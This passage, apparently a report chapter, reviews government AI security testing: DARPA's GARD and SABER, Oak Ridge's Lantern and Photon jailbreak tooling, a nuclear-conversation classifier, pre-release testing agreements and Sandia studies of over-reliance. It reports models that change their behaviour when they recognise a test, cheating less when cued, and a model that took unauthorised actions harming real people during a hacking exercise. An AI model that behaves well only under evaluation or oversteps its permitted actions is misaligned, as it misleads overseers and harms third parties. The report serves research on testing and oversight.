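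DARPA planned to wind GARD down in the 2024 fiscal year and pass its results to other parts of the Pentagon. According to Matt Turek of DARPA, quoted in DefenseScoop (2024), the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and digital noise, and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. But "state-of-the-art" means only that the defences compared well with others, most of which were weak. DARPA's announcements about GARD don't report the defences' accuracy under attacks tailored to each of them, which is needed to judge how much protection they give.

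GARD's clearest legacy is its test software. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) lists a virtual testbed, a toolbox and a dataset for finding weaknesses and testing defences. Other laboratories could keep using these after the programme's funding ended. However, GARD has not achieved the guaranteed robustness it was named for, since common machine-learning methods still lack a proof of security.

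### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge was one of the laboratories that took up the toolbox. Researchers at its Center for AI Security Research look for weaknesses in models and in everything around them. The laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists hardware, software, data supply chains, links to physical machinery and human procedures as parts of an assessment. For example, a model that watches for faults at a power station might resist every altered image and still be unsafe if a maintenance contractor could replace its training data.

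The centre can use other Oak Ridge facilities for this work. One is a cyber range, a simulated network where researchers can release malware and test how well an AI defender responds. Another laboratory on the site works on drones, vehicles and robots.

**Lantern** is the centre's tool for designing one attack at a time. Young and colleagues built it because academic papers report averages over thousands of images, while a real attacker trying to get past a face-recognition system needs only one altered photograph of a face and can keep adjusting it until it works.

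A Lantern user chooses a model, uploads an image, picks an attack from the GARD-supported toolbox and marks the area the attack may change. The toolbox has more than 30 built-in attacks that alter inputs. After each run, the screen shows the original image, the altered image and the difference between them. The user can then change a setting and try again. People who don't write software can also use Lantern, so it is useful for showing officials what an attack looks like.

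Young and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the attacker tries to make a classifier mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. They call the attack a success, but they also write that the model labelled the altered image a minivan, which is probably a slip. In the second, they attack a face-recognition model. With the standard settings, any change above a certain size leaves visible noise that would look suspicious. Tuning the settings, including how the size of the change is measured, made the attack subtler and more effective.

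These examples show why the 42% success rate in the earlier illustration could understate the danger from a patient attacker with one target. The attack failed on 550 images, but an hour of hand-tuning might make it succeed on some of them. Two examples chosen by the tool's makers can't establish how often tuning works, and the article gives no success rate for Lantern. Young and colleagues suggest connecting the tool to GARD's Armory to get more quantitative results.

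**Photon**, which Oak Ridge introduced in March 2026, is designed to speed up testing by automating the search for attacks and spreading it over the Frontier supercomputer (Jamison, 2026, *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*). Edmon Begoli, who directs the centre, told GovCIO Media & Research that an assessment by people takes "months and months", while a user may need to deploy a model within a month (*DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*).

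Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* describes Photon, a system that searches for weaknesses in AI models. The researchers adapted DeepHyper, their software for finding the best settings for a neural network, to find the settings that do a model most harm. Photon starts with published attacks, refines those that work, and keeps searching for new weaknesses to exploit. Many attack programs run at once and share what they find, so a success in one part of the computer immediately changes the search elsewhere. The process ends when the model's performance stops getting worse.

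Photon can run 60,000 jailbreaks, or prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, in an hour. A person writing one prompt a minute for eight hours a day would need 125 working days to write that many. The software also kept 1,920 of Frontier's processors busy more than 95% of the time, which is hard to do on a machine of that size.

These figures measure only how fast Photon works. Oak Ridge's announcement does not include how many jailbreaks succeeded, which models they succeeded against or how many of the weaknesses a human team would have missed. If 60 of the 60,000 prompts worked, the success rate would be 0.1%, but whether that was alarming would depend on what the model then did. The stopping rule also has limits, because a search that finds no further damage may have missed some that other methods would find.

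Few of the centre's numbers are public, partly because of secrecy. Oak Ridge has restricted the results of an internal project by Begoli and several colleagues on finding weaknesses in AI models at scale. This is understandable, because a list of working attacks on models the government uses would help an enemy. But outsiders can't judge whether a supercomputer finds more serious weaknesses or only the same ones sooner.

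### Why an attack that works on a screen may fail outdoors

Lantern and Photon attack models inside a computer, where a pattern that fools a model has exact colours and occupies a known part of the picture. Printing the pattern changes its colours. When it is put up in a field, the sun may cause glare, and a moving camera sees it from changing distances and angles. The camera's processing then alters the picture before it reaches the model. A vehicle may also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a pattern designed for a camera may not affect it.

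An attacker also needs access to the system. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, notes that earlier work often assumed direct access to the model's inputs and full knowledge of its weights. An enemy in the field would first have to break into a computer or capture a vehicle. DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how well an attack will work, and considers it an open question whether any attack reaches that bound in practice.

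This is reasonable for a single attack on a model, but laboratory tests can miss dangers to the whole system, so a drone could fail in the field even if its model did well on a screen. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for bidders by the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, marks eight points of attack on a diagram of a drone's AI system. An enemy could, for instance, alter the scenery that the drone learns from, corrupt the feed from a sensor, break into the training database or interfere with the model's output on its way to the controls. According to the slides, nobody had combined physical, electronic and computer attacks with attacks on the model itself.

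Even a correct laboratory measurement of an attack on a model is a poor guide to what the machine using that model will do. Suppose an attack fools a model on 42% of video frames, and that each frame is independent of the others. A drone that loses its target only after five wrong frames in a row would lose it in about 1% of five-frame runs, while a vehicle that brakes if any of the five is wrong would brake in about 93% of them. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true percentages would differ, but testing the model alone would not reveal the difference between the two machines. According to DARPA's web page for its SABER programme, the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

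### SABER's tests on a ground vehicle and a drone

DARPA started SABER in March 2025 to build an AI red team that the armed forces can copy, and to try it on machines that could enter service within one to three years. The Pentagon has long-established procedures for testing cybersecurity in the field, but none for AI. SABER covers AI that interprets sensor data, such as a program that recognises obstacles, but not chatbots or other generative systems. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that industry was already red-teaming generative models but paid little attention to the older kind of machine learning in battlefield systems.

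The programme lasts 24 months. It starts with four months of preparation, followed by a nine-month exercise with a self-driving ground vehicle, a nine-month exercise with a rotary-wing drone, and two months to write up the results. Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. DARPA told bidders to budget for trips to Seattle and to West Point, New York.

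The ground vehicle has to cross rough terrain to reach a goal, and the attackers try to reduce its average speed. It is likely to have cameras, heat sensors, satellite positioning, lidar and radar, so an attack that blinds only the cameras might achieve little. The drone has fewer sensors, mainly cameras. The attackers try to make it fail a reconnaissance or strike mission, which it has to complete without direct human control because an enemy may jam its radio link.

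In SABER, an attack counts only if it works through the AI. Attackers may corrupt the sensor data so that the AI steers the wrong way, but they may not break into the vehicle and turn the wheels directly. This rule keeps the research focused on weaknesses specific to AI. A real enemy won't follow it, so even complete SABER results would leave out some ways to stop the vehicle.

The call for proposals promised the attackers no passwords, ready-made backdoors or copy of the model's weights before an attack. DARPA's later *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare four levels of access. Gray-box attackers, who know part of the model, fall between white-box and black-box attackers. At the fourth level, "hidden-box", attackers apparently can't even send the model inputs and see its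 answers.

The comparison between hidden-box and white-box attacks could be one of SABER's most useful results. If the vehicle slows down almost as much under a hidden-box attack as under a white-box one, guarding the model's weights will do little to protect it. If only the white-box attack works, the army should spend its money on keeping the weights secret.

### How SABER keeps score

DARPA combines the results of each experiment in one number, AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

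ARTE = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from zero to one, and the three θ values are weights that add up to one. A higher ARTE means a better attack. DARPA expects the score to exceed that of the first experiment by 10% in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth.

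In a hypothetical example, a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour averages 16 under attack, so P is 0.8. T and C are both 0.6, and P has a weight of one half and the others a quarter each. The sum in the brackets is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.7, and ARTE is about 1.43. Over the next few months, the red team makes its attack much faster and cheaper, which reduces T and C to 0.2, but the vehicle still averages 16 kilometres an hour. The sum is now 0.5 and ARTE is 2.0, an improvement of 40%, which meets the team's final target.

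Scoring attacks this way makes some sense because an enemy can use a cheap, quick attack far more often than an expensive one. But an officer deciding whether to send the vehicle out will want to know how much it slows down, so DARPA should report P, T and C separately. For the drone, Bastian's slides appear to divide the mission failure rate under attack by the normal success rate, which would give the best scores to attacks that cause the fewest failures. The call for proposals avoids this problem by defining the score as performance under attack divided by normal performance.

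The targets may also be easy to reach. The red team has only existing tools in the first experiment, and DARPA told bidders that it expected little or nothing from the performers' own tools at that point. By the ninth month the team will have new tools, but also months of practice against the same machine. SABER is supposed to test whether a red team does better with the new tools than without them. To separate the effect of the tools from the effect of practice, DARPA would need a second team that got the same practice but kept the old tools, and the published plan does not include one.

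A related difficulty is that DARPA puts the same government team in charge of carrying out the attacks and of designing and evaluating the exercises, even though ARTE largely measures that team's performance. The team may include national laboratories and contract research centres. Companies develop the attack tools, and other research teams lend the machines. In TrojAI, by contrast, NIST tested detectors that other people had built. A vehicle's speed is hard to misreport, but somebody has to choose the weights and decide how to score time and cost, and it would be better if somebody outside the red team did this.

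Defence is outside SABER's scope. The attackers will report what they learn to the machines' owners, but the programme does not require the owners to add a defence and then face a new attack designed to beat it, a step that many defences have failed. SABER therefore covers only the first half of the test cycle, though under much more realistic conditions than GARD.

### Awards and results so far

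DARPA had hoped to begin in early November 2025, but the first known contract came three months later. BAE Systems received it on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts the contract at $3.9 million and reports that Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. The three contracts total $12.6 million.

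If the 24 months began with the February award, the ground vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise until November 2027. Some of the machines DARPA had in mind in 2025 could be in service by then. The public record for 2026 contains only contract announcements and no measurements from either machine. Little more may become public after the exercises end, because some of the work is classified up to Secret and performers need DARPA's approval to publish anything.

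## How government laboratories test commercial AI models for dangerous abilities

Government laboratories also test chatbots and other commercial models for knowledge and skills that could help someone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, or break into important computers. Unlike the attack tests described so far, which look for ways to make a model fail, these tests look for harmful tasks that a model does well, such as giving correct help with a nerve agent.

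Nuclear weapons are the clearest reason to involve a weapons laboratory. If a company's tester asks a model about a problem in bomb design and gets a long, confident answer, the tester probably can't tell whether the physics is right. The company needs to block the answer if it is right, but a wrong answer may do no more than waste a bomb-maker's time. The people who can tell the difference are mostly weapons designers, who are not allowed to discuss the details with anyone who lacks a security clearance.

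Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged that this secrecy makes the risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse them for purposes such as weapons development. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in one before. The tests need a closed setting because a well-chosen question about weapon design can reveal a secret, even if the model's answer is useless.

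### A classifier for nuclear conversations

The NNSA's experts could recognise a dangerous conversation, but they couldn't simply share what they had learned from these tests, because a full explanation might have been secret. The solution was a classifier, a separate AI system that reads conversations with Claude and labels them concerning or harmless.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA staff wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. An expert can keep such a list shareable by naming a combination of topics that should raise concern without explaining why it would help someone build a bomb. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier.

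Anthropic had to test the classifier without exposing its users' conversations to the government, so it took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more like them, some concerning and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the process.

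In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test was too small to show that the classifier would not flag legitimate teaching, medical or research discussions, although Anthropic took the results as a sign that it wouldn't.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts and made no other mistakes, which gave it an error rate of 3.8% across all prompts. About 73% of the prompts (3.8/5.2) were therefore concerning. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and only about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

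Now suppose the classifier's true false-alarm rate is p. The chance that it raises no false alarm on n harmless prompts is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually treat a value of p as too high to be believable if this chance is below 5%. The highest value that remains believable comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier wrongly flags none of 80 harmless prompts, the approximate 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate (3/n) is a little under 4%. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100 would have a 45% chance of a perfect score on a test of this size.

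Because dangerous conversations are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate would make most of the classifier's alerts false. If 100,000 people asked harmless questions about nuclear subjects and 10 asked dangerous ones, the classifier would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or 10 of the dangerous conversations. A reviewer would read more than 100 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. Cutting the false alarms to 10 would require a rate of 0.01%, and testing for that rate would take about 30,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm.

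The 3/n rule is also valid only if the test prompts resemble what the classifier will meet in use. Anthropic's did not fully match, because when it ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it found that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the made-up ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were merely about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified them as harmless. This arrangement is sensible because some false alarms from the first system are acceptable if the second removes most of them.

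There is less evidence that the classifier catches real misuse. It flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers sent to Claude, but they didn't know about the classifier and weren't trying to evade it. Someone who knew about it could reword a question until it got through. In its account of the launch, Anthropic reports neither a detection rate against such an attacker nor a false-alarm rate for real traffic.

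Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In a later announcement about the Genesis Mission, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department. That listing refers to building the classifier and doesn't show whether it is still running.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The NNSA's work with Anthropic covered one company and one kind of weapon. In November 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) set up a taskforce for a wider range of risks. The taskforce, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

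The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten national laboratories that joined the taskforce at the start: the three weapons laboratories, Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. The Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health also took part.

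Members provide experts and equipment, and work together to develop new tests, assess risks, and run red-teaming exercises. This could avoid a lot of duplicated effort. If a model is good at both chemistry and programming, for instance, chemists at one laboratory and security specialists at another can examine the same version of it. The founding announcement does not assign tests to specific laboratories, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

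The taskforce continued after the change of president. In May 2026, NIST updated its copy of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, to report that TRAINS had continued to expand and had participants from more than 10 agencies. TRAINS therefore probably still operates, but the update doesn't name any models it has tested or give any results.

Soon afterwards, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop releasing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026). Other bodies are still publishing some of the test methods. In October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks it produced with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*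 (2026).

### Access to models before release

Testers need access to a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix problems. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to provide this access in August 2024, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed their own agreements in May 2026.

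Under the new agreements, developers may supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This helps testers because a chatbot with its normal safeguards may refuse a question about nerve agents that it could answer well. Testers who saw only the refusal would learn about the safeguards but not the underlying ability, which a user might reach with a jailbreak.

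President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which may happen well before the public release. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners.

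The order is mainly about cybersecurity, and its section on testing doesn't name the Energy Department. Officials can bring in other agencies "as appropriate", so a weapons laboratory might help, but it isn't guaranteed a role. The classified benchmark measures only hacking ability, so nuclear, chemical and biological tests still depend on the agreements with the centre and on TRAINS.

The administration finished the framework by early August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). By early September the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, according to Hale (2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not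 published the document (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The framework remained unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several unresolved issues, including which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether a participating company may still share its model with foreign governments. The last issue matters to the British AI Security Institute, which also tests American models before release.

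Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help hackers, and developers could tune their models to it. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the rules. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, officials would keep the red-teaming benchmarks classified but publish a threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them.

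Critics also disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if officials defined covered models narrowly or if the review was too short. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that no developer can safely decline. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

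The order rules out a licensing requirement, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Whether the scheme is voluntary in practice depends on what would happen to a company that refused, and no company is known to have refused. If Conner is right, the testers will probably see every important model. But a company under that much pressure will find it hard to challenge a bad test, especially if it can't discuss the results in public.

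### When a model recognises the test

Even testers with full access to a model can get a misleading result if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. It might hide an ability, or behave better than it would in ordinary use.

The British institute reported in December 2026 that models now very often considered whether they were being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The finding was part of a wider study of whether monitors can catch misbehaving AI agents. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that let monitors do this were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

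A model that considers whether it is being tested may still act as it would have otherwise. Anthropic tried to count the cases where this consideration affected behaviour by examining its models' internal signals during its own tests. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these percentages don't show how the models' behaviour changed, or by how much.

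One small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measured the change directly by giving models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The researcher called the work, done in a couple of days, "very tentative". It covers a single artificial task, and cheating is different from hiding knowledge about weapons. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough that a laboratory should check for the same effect in its own tests.

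The 3/n rule shows how a model's awareness of being tested can weaken even a large test. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves, but in 960 of the runs it considers that it may be in a test. Only the other 40 runs can be evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and its true rate of misbehaviour in those conditions could still be about 7%. Even those 40 runs may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

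Mistakes in the other direction can be more immediately dangerous. In July 2026, the British institute ran a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

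The institute's researchers recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so belief in a simulation was at best a partial excuse. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

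Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning shows that it thinks it is in a simulation. This makes it harder for developers to dismiss awkward results, but it doesn't address good behaviour that occurs only because the model has recognised a test. To detect that, testers need to compare the model's behaviour with and without a clue that it is being tested, as peralice did, and cheema wants Anthropic to report the size and direction of the clue's effect. A better but harder solution is a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

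Safety precautions can interfere with that solution. After the July incident, the British institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests, and by October it could resume most of the paused tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes were sensible, but restricting a model's internet access gives it one more clue that it is in a test, and a hacker outside the laboratory won't have the same restrictions.

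### The security objection to close partnerships

Laboratories and companies have to exchange models, data or expertise to do this work, and each exchange can give a spy another way in. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that although the most secret nuclear systems run on networks with no outside connection, much of the work around them is done on less protected computers. If companies and universities share data with a laboratory, an intruder can attack whichever of them has the weakest security. The Chinese-linked group Silk Typhoon has already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take sensitive data from other targets.

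Wentz also worries about misunderstandings. Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a shared computer to steal a company's model weights. American officials might mistake this for an attempt to spy on nuclear weapons and respond much more strongly than they would to ordinary commercial theft. The prospect of such a response could deter some thieves, but the mistake could also turn a minor intrusion into a crisis.

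The companies face a risk too. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive model details and information on cyber threats could become a target. A laboratory that holds an unreleased model with its safeguards removed has something a hostile government would very much want. The June order subjects the government's access to requirements on cybersecurity, confidentiality and insider risks but does not specify them.

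Supporters of the partnerships reply that the laboratories would lose too much by staying away. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, and Wentz expects such systems to help find faults in the nuclear stockpile and detect intruders. He wants to keep the partnerships and protect them better, for example by verifying everyone who gets access to shared scientific data and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

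His objection applies more strongly to joint scientific projects than to testing. A scientific partnership may need to exchange large amounts of data for years. In a test, the company can deliver a model to a closed network, and the laboratory need only send back its findings. The nuclear classifier required more sharing because Anthropic had to receive the list of indicators, and a topic's presence on that list hints that weapons experts consider it important. Someone who stole a copy of the classifier could also practise getting past it.

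## How laboratories measure whether people trust AI advice too much or too little

Psychologists at some of the laboratories that test AI models on their own also study how often people accept a model's wrong answers (over-reliance) or reject its right ones (under-reliance). Sandia has finished several of these experiments, mainly for nuclear inspection. Most of the recent work at Idaho and Pacific Northwest consists of literature reviews and plans.

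### Why ratings are not enough

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it, for example from one to seven, but these ratings are a poor guide to how much people depend on automation. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research on both and found that the correlation between them across people was quite low on average.

People's ratings of an AI assistant can differ widely from how much they rely on it. In one of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. A laboratory that used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the assistant had not misled them. When participants got no feedback on whether the advice was right, the assistant's quality did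 not affect how much they relied on it, but they still rated better assistants somewhat higher. People can notice that advice is poor and follow it anyway, so experimenters need to measure both ratings and reliance to detect this.

High trust may also have little to do with the quality of the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the example of someone who trusts a system because it agrees with them, without properly assessing what it recommends.

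Researchers often measure behaviour with a set-up borrowed from studies of advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. The simplest measure is how often the two agree, but this includes cases where the judge would have given the same answer anyway. Many experimenters therefore record an answer before the advice and another after it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures of the change. The "switch fraction" is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. For numerical estimates, the "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the AI's estimate. Someone who first guesses 100 kilograms, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

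These numbers measure how much people rely on advice. To find out whether they were right to rely on it, the experimenter has to know the correct answers and score good and bad advice separately.

### A worked example

Suppose an inspector sorts 100 containers into "opened" and "unopened" with the help of an AI adviser that classifies 80 of them correctly. The inspector follows 72 of the 80 correct answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

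| | Adviser right (80 cases) | Adviser wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector follows the advice | 72 correct decisions | 12 errors |
| Inspector rejects the advice | 8 errors | 8 correct decisions |

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = 12/20 = 60%

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice = 8/80 = 10%

The pair makes 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions, exactly as many as the adviser alone. The inspector caught eight of the adviser's errors and added eight new ones. For any decision with two choices:

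pair's score − adviser's score = (wrong advice rejected − right advice rejected) / all cases

The pair may do worse than this when there are more than two choices, because an inspector who rejects one wrong answer can still pick another.

With the same habits, an inspector can do better or worse than the adviser alone, depending on how accurate the adviser is. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, an inspector with 60% over-reliance and 10% under-reliance scores 75%, five points better than the adviser. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the same inspector scores 87.5%, which is 7.5 points worse than the adviser. With the more accurate adviser, the inspector has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overrule by mistake.

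An obvious remedy for over-reliance is to tell people to be more suspicious, but this can backfire. Idaho National Laboratory's *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes a method that would reveal the problem. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell right advice from wrong from how readily they accept advice in general. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is:

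d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The inspector follows 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03. Someone who accepted advice at random would score zero.

Suppose a warning makes the inspector more suspicious but no better at spotting errors, so d′ is unchanged. The inspector now follows only 80% of the right advice and about 43% of the wrong advice. An experimenter who measured only over-reliance would call the warning a success, because over-reliance fell from 60% to 43%, even though the pair's score also fell, from 80% to about 75%.

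### Sandia's visual search experiments

Sandia did its experiments for nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes to detect misuse of civilian nuclear programmes. IAEA analysts have more images and camera recordings than they can review, so researchers are developing AI systems to help.

In Sandia's basic task, a participant looks at a cloudy grey image and decides whether it contains a letter T with a centred crossbar. The image is full of similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. A simulated AI system draws a box around any shape it identifies as a T. Because the researchers invent the system's output, they can set its error rate exactly. Most participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs.

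Matzen (2022), in *When Does Seeing Become Believing?*, describes an experiment with 210 participants and six levels of model accuracy, from 50% to 95%. In a third of its errors, the model missed a target. In another third, it drew a box around a shape in an image without a target, and in the rest, it missed the target and drew a box around something else.

*Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, found that people judged 79% of the images correctly without help and did better with the boxes, even when the model was right only half the time. With two choices, that is no better than a coin flip, but a box still helps because it shows people where to look. They can check the shape inside it in a moment, so a good hint saves more time than a bad one wastes.

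People and the model together also scored higher than either did alone. A participant who accepted everything from the 50% model would have scored about 67%, because saying that an image contains a target is still correct when the model misses the target and puts a box in the wrong place. That is well below the 79% that people scored alone.

People's overall accuracy rose with the model's, but they became less likely to notice its mistakes. They also answered faster, which suggests they were searching less carefully. The researchers saw the same pattern, a small-scale version of Endsley's automation conundrum, in another experiment where all of a model's errors were of one type.

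A more accurate model can be the better choice even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose people catch 60% of the errors of a model that is 80% accurate, but only 40% of the errors of one that is 95% accurate. In 1,000 images, they would miss 80 of the weaker model's errors and 30 of the stronger model's. Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to aim for reasonable performance and not worry much about further small improvements. That advice is hard to accept for this reason, and because their own participants kept getting more accurate as the model did.

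Gastelum and colleagues give more convincing advice about types of error. They recommend setting models to flag more shapes and accepting the extra false alarms, because participants found it harder to notice a missed target than a box in the wrong place, and often failed to find more than half of the unmarked targets. This suits the IAEA, whose safeguards department has "zero tolerance" for missed targets in some uses, according to Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*. But people may start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

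Sandia also tested whether expertise protects people from a model's errors. Participants searched photographs for the curved cooling towers found at some power stations, with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. The novices came from Mechanical Turk, and a small number of experts on the nuclear fuel cycle came from Sandia's staff. Both groups benefited from correct output. Wrong output made the novices less accurate than they were without help, but did not reduce the experts' accuracy.

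This is a reason to be cautious about the other results, nearly all of which come from novices. But there were few experts, and they were looking for something they knew well. Gastelum and colleagues expect that inspectors may behave more like novices when they meet unfamiliar equipment.

### VAL, the voice assistant

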